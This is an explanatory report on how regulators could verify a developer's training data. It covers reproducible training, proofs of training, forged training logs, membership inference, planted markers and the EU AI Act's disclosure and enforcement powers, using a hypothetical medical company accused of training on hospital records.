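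For *Verde*, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of operations that adds numbers in the same order on every type of chip. Their company, Gensyn, published a much larger test in September 2026. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used RepOps to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, which took about a month on 48 H100 chips. They also fixed the order of the data and of the communication between chips. Gensyn released the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can now repeat a step on a single graphics processor, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and should get the same bits.

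Arun and colleagues measured an overhead of about 60 per cent for RepOps on a model with one billion parameters. Donaghy and colleagues found that their reproducible version was 5.2 times slower than well-optimised ordinary software on the same 48 chips. Hashing the full state after every step, as they did in the real run, makes it about 6.7 times slower by their own figures, though they expect to remove most of the delay from hashing. They used 8-bit arithmetic because the reproducible 16-bit version was even slower, and the model's predictions were somewhat worse than those of an ordinary 16-bit version trained on the same data. Few companies would accept the slowdown and the weaker predictions for their largest models unless a law or a treaty required it.

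Somebody would have to repeat all 80,957 training steps before the audit could guarantee, as Donaghy and colleagues say it does, that the company trained the model exactly as declared. At the speed they report for one server, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and roughly 2.4 years for the whole run. They propose dividing the steps among many volunteers, which could work for a public model with public data. Volunteers who repeated only 300 random steps would have a 0.4 per cent chance of finding a single bad step.

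### Fingerprints after every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the computation needed to check a run by recording a fingerprint of every step and repeating only about 1 per cent of the steps. The fingerprint contains a hash of the batch, a hash of the optimizer's state (the running averages that training uses to set each step) and a sketch of the weights. To make the sketch, a program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random vectors. Liu and Sharma prove that altering the weights between steps without changing the sketch requires altering many weights at once, which makes the change easier to detect by other means.

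During training, the program repeats randomly chosen steps while their data and weights are still in memory, so the company doesn't have to store thousands of checkpoints. In tests on models of 100 million to two billion parameters, this made training take at most 19% longer on two linked chips. The method reliably detected added, removed and substituted data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. In the same comparison, the memory tests of Choi and colleagues did poorly at detecting added data.

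In those experiments, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly through the run. If the company scattered its 10,000 hospital records over 10,000 batches, a check of 1 per cent of the steps would almost certainly include some of them. If it packed them into ten batches, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

The practical version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the company's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the company cannot forge, copy or modify this program, which is a lot to assume when the company has full control of the computer and a strong reason to cheat. They say a cryptographic proof of the program's execution could replace the disguise, but the disguised version is faster. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking outsourced training, notes that a trusted execution environment can also tie such records to particular hardware.

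Whichever method the regulator uses, it should check that the transcript ends in the weights that the company committed to in March. Otherwise the company could present a flawless record of a different model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that individual chips could also save occasional signed snapshots of their memory during training, which the company's transcript would then have to match. In June 2025 the paper estimated that this was one to five years away.

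Whoever repeats any of the training also has to see the transcript, so the medical company would have to hand over its data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust and giving the regulator only hashes. Cryptographic proofs of training could keep the transcript secret without such a cluster, but Arun and colleagues put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 10,000 times the original computation or more.

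## Cryptographic proofs about training and trained models

A zero-knowledge proof could let the medical company prove claims about its training run to the regulator without handing over its data, code or weights. But researchers use "proof of training" for two different claims, only one of which is about the training data.

In a process proof, the company publishes one commitment to its dataset, c_D, and another to its finished weights, c_W. It then proves that it knows a dataset D and weights W such that

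Commit(D) = c_D, Commit(W) = c_W and W = Train(W₀, D, settings),

where W₀ stands for the starting weights. In an outcome proof, the company proves only that it knows weights W such that

Commit(W) = c_W and Score(W, S) = v,

where S is a set of test texts and v is the claimed score. The dataset D does not appear in this second statement. The company could make a valid outcome proof for weights that it had trained on the forbidden records, stolen or edited by hand.

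### Proving every step

A process proof has to cover every update to the weights. Take a model with a single weight, w = 2, which makes its prediction by multiplying the input by w. The next record in the training order has input 3 and correct output 5. The company has to prove four things:

1. The record (3, 5) is in the committed dataset, and the agreed order assigns it to this step.
2. The forward pass gives 2 × 3 = 6, which is 1 too high.
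3. The gradient is the error times the input, or 1 × 3 = 3.
4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the optimizer changes the weight to 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

The company commits to 1.7, and the next step must start from that commitment. Without the first item, the company could train on any record, and without the last, it could replace 1.7 with any number.

In each layer of a language model, the forward pass multiplies the activations by a weight matrix. In training, the backward pass needs two more products of similar size, one to pass the error back to the previous layer and one to find the gradient for the weights. Sumcheck can verify the products, and lookups can verify the derivatives of functions such as softmax. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, also keeps two running averages for every weight, and the proof has to carry both from step to step.

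The company must also train in the same whole-number arithmetic that the proof uses, because small rounding differences would grow into different final weights. Many updates are so small that rounding down would discard them. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) therefore rounds to the nearest value. On a standard image test, this raised the accuracy of three models by about 10 to 11 percentage points compared with rounding down.

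A million separate step proofs would be a lot for the regulator to check. Recursion avoids this by including the verifier's check in the computation that the company proves. Suppose the proof π₁ shows that W₁ follows from W₀. For the next step, the company proves that it has a π₁ that a verifier would accept and that W₂ follows from W₁. The resulting proof, π₂, is about the same size as π₁ and replaces it. After a million steps, the regulator checks only the last proof, although the company still has to prove every step.

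### From 1,000 weights to ten million

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defined the process claim and tested a proof of it on logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features to choose between two answers. The model had about 1,000 weights and was trained on 262,144 records. Preparatory work on the data took nearly an hour, and the final stage of proving then took under ten minutes.

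Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit, a system that can prove training for MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters. Proving one update on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. On photographs of 23 skin diseases, training in ZkAudit's arithmetic reached 38.5 per cent accuracy, and ordinary training reached 39.0 per cent. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the training in full, but they estimated the cost of the proofs. By their estimate, proving a complete run would cost as little as $282 for accuracy within one percentage point of ordinary training.

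*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that uses recursion. The final proof is under two megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training runs. Kaizen was tested on VGG-11, an image network with ten million parameters, using batches of 16 images. The February 2024 preprint reports a proving time of 22 minutes per iteration. A later comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 882 seconds (about 15 minutes).

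At 882 seconds per iteration, Kaizen would take 184 days to prove 18,000 training iterations of the small image network, and 28 years to prove a million. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used to test their training transcripts had 18,000 steps. Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model from 2024, has about 40,000 times as many parameters as the image network, and each of its training batches contained millions of tokens.

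*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) quotes an estimate that existing proof methods would multiply the cost of a frontier training run by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Using more machines could shorten the proving time but would not reduce the cost.

### Why fine-tuning is easier

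Fine-tuning usually takes thousands of steps rather than a million, and a method called LoRA reduces the number of weights that change. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many, and only these need gradients and optimizer averages. The company can commit to W once and reuse the commitment at every step.

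The proof still has to cover the frozen matrices, because every text passes forward through them and the error passes back through them. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on an A100, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 3,000 steps on the largest model would therefore take nearly nine days.

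Xia and colleagues, one of whom had helped to build the system, also measured it themselves. For a model with seven billion parameters, opening the commitments to the weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. Opening the commitments to the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds for 2,048. Checking took 14 to 31 per cent as long as proving, so a regulator who had to check every step separately would also need a lot of computing power.

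*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) describes a system that recursively combines proofs of individual LoRA training steps. Each step proof covers the choice of records, the forward and backward passes, and the AdamW update. The final proof is about four megabytes and takes under 0.2 seconds to check. Proving a step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. The main dataset has 200,000 examples, or 3,125 batches of 64, so proving one pass through it would take 15 to 27 hours. Xia and colleagues list the size of the underlying model as not reported, so it is impossible to tell how impressive these times are.

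A more serious concern is that these proofs may not rule out training on undeclared records. Akgül and colleagues accept an updated weight if it is within a tolerance of the exact result, and their default allowance for softmax errors alone is 0.003. AdamW usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, and LoRA learning rates are commonly between 0.0001 and 0.0003. If the software applies the tolerance to each weight, as the paper describes, a company could move a weight at least ten times as far as honest training would, use that freedom to train on undeclared records, and still produce a valid proof. Proofs did fail when the researchers altered the learning rate or another optimizer setting, but a simple comparison with the declared settings would catch both changes. A regulator should ask for a much tighter tolerance before relying on this design.

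None of these experiments proves a reinforcement learning run, in which the model writes its own training data.

### Proving only sampled steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only the training steps an auditor selects. The company would commit to the architecture, the data and the starting weights before training. During the run, its chips would hash six sets of intermediate numbers per layer at every step, and the auditor's devices would hash the traffic between servers. This second record would make it harder for the company to invent a run. Once both records were fixed, the auditor would pick a step, and the company would repeat it and prove randomly chosen parts of the calculation.

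The proof would cover the 16-bit floating-point arithmetic that the chips used, so the company would not have to train in whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training would cost 2 to 10 per cent more, mainly because the chips would have to give repeatable results. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include many of the largest current models.

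They compare their approach to the PCP theorem, a result in computer science under which a verifier can check a long proof by reading a few random places in it. The prover must first rewrite the proof in a redundant form that spreads any error widely. Their design instead hashes the raw numbers from training, so an error stays where it occurred. Random selection could therefore miss hospital records used in only a few steps, just as it can when the regulator re-runs segments.

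### Proving a score instead

For some simple models, a proof about the finished weights can also reveal something about the training data. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that a model is close to the best possible one for the committed dataset, without proving the whole training process. This works when the dataset determines a single best model, as it typically does in logistic regression, but large neural networks have no such single best model to compare against.

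In zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a language model does on texts that an auditor chooses. The protocol has four stages:

1. The auditor chooses the objective, such as the average loss, and the range of acceptable scores. The company fixes the program that will calculate the score.
2. The company commits to its weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The company calculates the score and proves that the committed weights produced it.

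The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave a text's next two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the losses would be 0.69 and 1.39, with an average of 1.04. The proof is much like a proof of inference with this calculation added at the end.

The company has to commit to its weights before it sees the test cases, so that it can't change the weights to suit them. If it saw 500 patient cases first, it could fine-tune the model until it had memorised the answers, commit to those weights and produce a valid proof of an excellent score. The auditor has to write new cases for each audit, since the company can train its next model on the old ones. Public benchmarks would be a poor source of cases for the same reason.

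The computation needed doesn't depend on how long the company trained the model. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. At 131 seconds each, proving 500 cases of that length would take about 18 hours.

Liang and colleagues calculated these times by timing the main operations separately, using made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and adding the results, rather than by timing complete proofs. The operations were the matrix products in the attention, feed-forward and output layers, along with normalisation, activation functions and softmax. Softmax accounted for 56 to 64 per cent of the time on the smaller models. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they estimated some times from measurements at other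 sizes. The company must also commit to the weights once, which took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and would take roughly half an hour for the largest. The proof relies on the same elliptic curve as zkLLM, so the December 2026 announcement raises the same doubts about it.

Liang and colleagues present these times as an improvement on Kaizen and ZkAudit, but unlike zkLLMPoT, those systems prove how training changed the weights. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate does not guarantee a model's provenance.

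### The question about the hospital records

Suppose the company had enough computing power to generate an exact process proof of the medical model's whole training run, from random starting weights to the weights it committed to in March. If the company had trained on even one hospital record missing from the committed dataset, it could not produce a valid proof, because the update at that step would not follow from the declared data. Spot checks on a transcript cannot give this assurance when the forbidden records are few and close together.

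The regulator would still need to know whether the hospital records were in the committed dataset. ZkAudit has a second stage for such questions. An auditor supplies a function, and the company proves the function's result on its hidden data. In a copyright audit, the function compares every training image with a rights holder's image and checks that none is too similar. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues did this for 1,020 flower photographs for $108, apparently not counting the proof of training. At the same price per item, checking a million records would cost about $106,000, though medical text would need a different measure of similarity.

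Neither stage can show that the company described its data truthfully. In the design by Akgül and colleagues, each entry in the dataset includes its source, licence and subject tags. The proof can enforce a rule such as a limit of 5 per cent on medical items. But if the company tagged a hospital record as "general", the record would not count towards the limit and the proof would still be valid. A calculation on the licence field also cannot show that a patient agreed to the use of the record. An outside body could publish a commitment to the records it had approved, and the company could prove that all its training data came from that list. The regulator would then depend on how carefully that body had checked the records.

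The company could also use another model to rewrite the hospital records as new case histories, and then commit only to those. A search for exact copies would find nothing, and a similarity test might miss a thorough rewrite. If the proof covered only fine-tuning, the company could have trained the starting weights on the original records.

An outcome proof would be much less useful here. The regulator could ask for the model's loss on medical text, and a low figure would show that the model predicts such text well. In earlier research that Liang and colleagues cite, extra training on biomedical text cut a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. But the medical company could have achieved a low loss by training on textbooks and journals it was free to use. The regulator could instead ask for the loss on the forbidden records, because an unusually low loss can suggest that a model has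 memorised a text. The proof would establish the figure, but the regulator would need a statistical method called membership inference to judge whether it was low enough to suggest that the company had trained on the records.

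## Proving that data was not used

The regulator could prove that the company had used a hospital record with one good piece of evidence, such as the record's entry in the training data. The company's denial, a non-use claim, is harder to prove because it covers every route by which the record could have affected the weights. For a record *d*, the argument needs four premises:

1. The declared dataset does not contain *d*.
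2. The weights came from the declared dataset and nothing else.
3. The starting weights owed nothing to *d*.
4. No item in the declared dataset carries *d*'s content in another form.

The company can prove the first premise without showing the regulator its dataset. It hashes every record, sorts the hashes and builds a Merkle tree on the sorted list. Suppose the hash of a hospital record starts with 57. The company shows the regulator two neighbouring entries, which start with 52 and 61. If the list is in order, which the company must also prove, the hospital record cannot be in it. Liu and Sharma's training record also lets a verifier check whether a run left out particular data. It includes a rolling hash, which a program can compute quickly for every stretch of a text, so the verifier can search for a fragment as well as a whole record. Both methods find only exact copies.

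### Different data, the same weights

The second premise depends on the methods for checking a training run, and spot checks can miss a few undeclared records. A company could also train on *d* and later falsify its account of the training run, replacing *d* with other data that lead to the same weights.

Finding a different record that produces the same update is easy in the one-weight model that illustrated proofs of training. The record with input 3 and correct output 5 moved the weight from 2 to 1.7. A record with input 1.5 and correct output 1 has the same effect. The model predicts 3, which is 2 too high, and 2 × 1.5 gives the same gradient of 3. Someone who sees only the weight before and after the update can't tell which record the company used.

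Neural networks have far more weights to match, but training averages the gradients over a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this forgeability. A dataset D′ forges D if, for every recorded step from weights Wᵢ to Wᵢ₊₁, D′ contains a batch B′ such that

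‖Wᵢ₊₁ − Update(Wᵢ, B′)‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. To remove *d* from the record, the company draws many random batches without *d* at each affected step and keeps the one that comes closest. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the finished weights nor a record of the run can formally prove the absence of *d*. Whether a company used *d* is a fact about what the company did, so they argue for auditing the training procedure itself.

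*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how a company accused of using *d* could defend itself legally with a forged log in which *d* never appears. This defence is called a proof of repudiation. The researchers could forge such logs for at least 98.8 per cent of the training images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8 per cent in a set of small photographs. The method failed for outliers, so a company might find it harder to deny using the record of a patient with a very rare disease than a routine record.

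These forgeries pass only if the verifier's tolerance is loose. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how far honest repeats of a training step differ from the original, using four small models (1,601 to 5.7 million parameters) trained on tables, images or text. In 32-bit arithmetic, the weights after an honest repeat were never more than about 0.000001 from the recorded ones. Forged batches that replaced every example missed the recorded weights by at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. In bfloat16, a less precise format common in large training runs, they still missed by about 100 times the largest honest error. A verifier who knows the size of honest errors would therefore reject such a record.

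The hospital records are a harder case, because a company might need to replace only one example in a large batch. When Suliman and colleagues replaced one example in 100 using bfloat16, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the honest error. The results varied a lot during training, and a forger has to succeed every time the record appears. But a language model may see a record only once, so the reassuring results from small models may not carry over.

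Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. With deterministic software, repeats on the same type of chip matched exactly, but repeats on a different type differed by up to 0.000001. A regulator that set the tolerance using only its own chips could therefore reject an honest company. Suliman and colleagues also looked for forgeries with no error. They proved that different batches can give identical gradients, but the images they constructed contained impossible pixel values. They conjecture that finding such forgeries with valid pixel values is computationally infeasible.

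To forge a log, a company must also be able to choose replacement data after seeing the weights. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the seed from the dataset, so that deleting *d* would change the seed. If training were bit-exact, the regulator could also set the tolerance to zero. Forgeability is therefore a strong objection to a log that a company produces after a complaint, but a much weaker one if the company committed to the data before training.

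### Base models, paraphrases and synthetic text

The third premise may be false if the model was built on an open base model, because the base model's developer may have trained it on the hospital records. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) would require training to start from random weights, which rules out using a base model, but few medical companies could afford to train a large model from scratch.

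The alternative is to examine the base model's own training data, which is possible only if its developer published it. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for its OLMo 2 models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad et al., 2026) searched all 8.3 tebibytes of it for passages of at least 40 words shared with its test documents, and removed 156 documents that matched. The medical company could run the same search for the hospital records. If it instead started from a model with open weights and secret training data, a provenance record (a log of where each component came from) could identify the base model but not establish the third premise.

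The fourth premise fails if somebody rewrote the records. An exact search misses a record if even one typing error has been corrected. Near-duplicate search tolerates more changes. A common version breaks each text into overlapping runs of five words and calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs the two texts share divided by the number of distinct runs in either. A 500-word record has 496 runs, and each changed word usually spoils five of them. If someone changes ten well-separated words, the texts share 446 of 546 runs, a similarity of 0.82, which a typical threshold of 0.8 would catch. With 50 changed words, the similarity drops to 0.33. The 40-word search is even easier to evade, because changing one word in every 40 leaves no matching passage long enough. A thorough rewrite by a language model would escape both searches, and a provenance record would reveal it only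 if the rewriter had logged the source.

Synthetic text can hide the connection further. For example, another company might train a model on the hospital records and use it to write 100,000 fictional case histories, which the medical company then buys in good faith. Neither kind of search would find anything unless the case histories contained long passages copied from the records. A provenance record could identify the model that wrote the cases, and a proof of inference could confirm it, but the regulator would then have to ask all four questions about that model. The parties also need to agree on how far back "use" extends. A ban on copying the records is easier to check than a ban on any model trained on the output of a model trained on them.

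### Looking for traces in the finished model

If the regulator has no reliable training record, it can look for traces of the data in the model's behaviour. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined membership inference as the problem of deciding, by querying a model, whether a given record was in its training data. They showed that models trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services could be vulnerable to such attacks. Their test data included hospital discharge records.

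Training a language model on a text tends to raise the probabilities it assigns to that text's tokens, and most tests check for this effect. Some texts are easy to predict even without training on them, so the stronger tests compare the model with a reference model that was not trained on the text.

Many published tests looked better than they were because researchers took texts from before a model's training cutoff as members of the training data and later texts as non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows non-members from one such benchmark that mention events in February 2023, while the members date from before 2017. A test could score well by separating the texts by subject matter. On several of these benchmarks, simple classifiers that did not use the model at all beat the best published tests.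 *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) reports a similar bias in a benchmark that mixed material from different periods with AI-generated pictures to evaluate tests on models that handle images.

Banaei and colleagues avoided the problem with a controlled experiment. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair into a 50-billion-token training stage for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The Allen Institute had already published the model produced by the same stage without the insertions. This gave the researchers a nearly perfect reference model, which no real investigator would have.

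A single exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2 per cent on average, but this was rarely enough to identify a document. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, tests without a reference model detected at most 1.6 per cent of the inserted documents. The main test with the near-perfect reference detected 3.8 per cent, and a refined version detected 8.8 per cent. Short posts from question-and-answer sites were easier to detect. The main test detected 52 per cent of them when its threshold was set for that type of text.

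On these figures, a negative result is weak evidence that a record was not used. If the regulator thinks it equally likely that the company did or did not use a particular record, and the 3.8 per cent test finds nothing, the probability that the company used it falls only from 50 per cent to 49.3. A positive result is also weak evidence when the company used few of the candidate documents. If it had used 200 of 100,000, the test would flag about eight of those 200 and about 1,000 documents that the company had not used.

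Repetition makes detection easier. The detection rate was 41 per cent for scientific papers inserted four times and 79 per cent for those inserted eight times, although each figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Later training weakens the trace. Documents inserted near the start of the stage kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end. The instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that followed left 89 per cent of the average effect.

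Near-duplicates can make a model appear to have seen a record that it never saw. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on news articles, leaving out certain articles but including close variants of them. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent flagged 99.7 per cent of the omitted articles as training data. Even after they removed near-duplicates above a similarity of 0.8 and retrained the model, less similar variants still caused a false-positive rate above 90 per cent in a test with a nominal rate of 5 per cent.

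Paraphrases with different wording had much less effect, causing false positives 10 per cent of the time at that setting. This helps an honest company that unknowingly trained on a paraphrase of somebody's article, but also a dishonest one that deliberately paraphrased the hospital records. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) found that the best membership tests became much less reliable when developers could paraphrase texts before training, even though the model still learned the content.

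### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference, which tests a whole collection, works better than testing one document because the small traces from each document add up. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting use at a 5 per cent false-positive rate when they used the near-perfect reference. They needed 87 when they used a more realistic reference, the public checkpoint from before the insertions.

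The comparison documents must closely resemble the documents being tested. Banaei and colleagues tested 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data, using posts from question-and-answer sites for comparison. More than 99.9 per cent of the time, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers, because learning from other papers had made all papers more predictable. The regulator would therefore need similar records, from the same hospital, that the company certainly never had.

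Zhang and colleagues object to dataset inference on principle. Its false-positive rate depends on how the company's model would have behaved without the data, and an outsider can't retrain the model to find out. Unpublished drafts are not a safe substitute for published articles, because other websites may have quoted or discussed the published ones. Confidential hospital records are less likely to have been quoted or discussed elsewhere, but an outsider still couldn't determine the false-positive rate.

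As with single documents, failing to detect that a collection was used does not prove that it wasn't. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard dataset-inference test detected only two of five collections that a model had trained on.

The PRISM test looks for positive evidence that a model was not trained on a collection of documents. It ranks the documents by how difficult they are for each model, then compares the suspect model's ranking with those of two other models. One is a reference model that was not trained on the collection. The other is a copy of the reference model that the tester has trained on the collection while making it imitate the suspect. If the suspect's ranking is closer to that of the original reference model, this suggests that the suspect was not trained on the collection either.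 The test needs the suspect model's logits and works with 100 to 150 documents.

In the main experiments, PRISM correctly cleared four models that had not trained on any of eight collections, and it did not clear a model that had trained on all of them. However, its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of reference model. Shetty and colleagues report results in which PRISM, using references of 70 million or 160 million parameters, wrongly clears the trained model for three of four collections. The p-value does not reveal this error, because it measures only whether the difference in agreement could be due to chance. PRISM also assumes that the company used all of a collection or none of it, so it does not cover a company that used a tenth of the hospital's records. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters.

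### Planted markers

The hospital could have made detection easier by planting a marker in its records before sharing them. Zhang and colleagues suggest a randomly chosen nine-digit number. The hospital later measures how probable the model finds the real number and ranks it against the alternatives. If the number played no part in training, then

P(real number ranks in the top *k* of *N*) ≤ *k*/*N*

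With a billion possible numbers, the hospital's number would rank in the top 1,000 by chance at most once in a million times. The hospital needs access to the model's probabilities and proof that it chose the number at random. It could provide that proof by committing to the number and the method of choosing it before releasing the records. It doesn't need to retrain the model or find comparable records.

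Chan and colleagues propose a different marker for a public trust that licenses training data. The trust would alter the data so that a model trained on it gives a secret reply to a particular prompt. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether any such marker could stay hidden, work when a model trains on the data only once, and leave the model's performance intact. The marker would also show only that a developer had used the trust's data, not that the developer had used no other data.

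If the marker number leaves no trace in the model, the hospital still cannot conclude that the company did not train on its records. The company may have filtered out the number or paraphrased the records, or the model may have seen the number too few times to learn it.

### What the evidence could support in a copyright case

Courts have not always needed technical tests. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), as Ertan and colleagues recount, the court held that Anthropic's use of books for training did not violate copyright law. The court relied on documents and the company's admissions about what it had used, without any analysis of the model's behaviour. The tests would matter more if a developer denied using a work and had no records, or had records that the other side distrusted.

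| Evidence | What it could help a rights holder show | What it could help a developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the committed training data | The data include the work or a close copy | The data include no exact copy |
| Re-run or exact proof of the whole training run | Undeclared data, if a re-run fails to match | No undeclared data entered the run |
| Membership test on one work | At most, grounds to demand records | Almost nothing |
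| Dataset inference on a collection | Probable use of the collection or close copies, given comparable unused works | Almost nothing |
| PRISM | Nothing | Some support for leaving out the whole collection |
| Random marker | Use, with a known limit on false accusations | Nothing |
| Long passages reproduced word for word | The text was in the training data | Nothing |

Zhang and colleagues regard a long reproduced passage as sound evidence of training because a model that never trained on the passage is very unlikely to produce it by chance. The model might still have trained on another copy. If a newspaper article also appeared on a partner's website, the developer could have licensed the partner's version, and neither the reproduced passage nor a membership test would show which version the developer had used.

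## What national and EU regulators need to know

A newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its articles usually has to sue before it can see the developer's records, but the European Commission can demand them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

### What companies must disclose under the AI Act

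*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Providers must also document how they trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and give the documents to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Developers that release their weights under an open licence are mostly exempt from the documentation requirements but must still publish the summary.

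The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers every stage of training, and the required detail depends on where the data came from:

- For text scraped from the web, the company lists the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer.
- It names each public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of its public data of that type.
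- For data licensed from rights holders, it states only that it has licences and for what type of content.
- It names other private datasets if they are already publicly known, and describes the rest in general terms.
- For synthetic data, it names any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data.

The forbidden hospital records would probably count as a private dataset. The medical company could truthfully write that it had used private clinical text containing personal data, and the regulator still wouldn't know which hospital's patients were involved. The total size wouldn't help either, because the company only picks one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens.

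The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the notice rules out checks on whether a company used specific content. It also leaves the lawfulness of the company's data collection to other laws, such as data protection law.

If the medical company modified another developer's model enough to become a provider, its summary would name the original model and cover only the data the company added. The template identifies a model by a versioned name, such as Llama 3.1-405B, and does not require a hash. If the original developer released the model in the EU before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to publish a summary. A company that trains a model further may have up to six months to update the summary, unless the new data require a significant change.

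Companies can show that they comply with Article 53 by following a code of practice or, once one exists, a European standard. Otherwise they must offer "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. A cryptographic proof could presumably count as one of those means, but the article doesn't mention it. The article does allow the Commission to set measurement methods that make documentation "comparable and verifiable", particularly for figures on computing and energy use.

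### The Commission's powers since August 2026

*Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (Springlex, 2024) lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, *Article 92* (European Commission, consolidated text) lets the Commission evaluate the model or have independent experts do so.

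Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, the European Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for permission to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, which helps to keep the test questions confidential. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law.

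An inspector with this access could hash the weights during an evaluation in March, hash the weights on the company's servers in June, and compare the two values without a cryptographic proof.

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish website TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients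 at more than thirty and suggests that some had not published a training summary.

In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Anyone enforcing a recall would need to know which versions of the models were available in the EU, but *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not comment on this.

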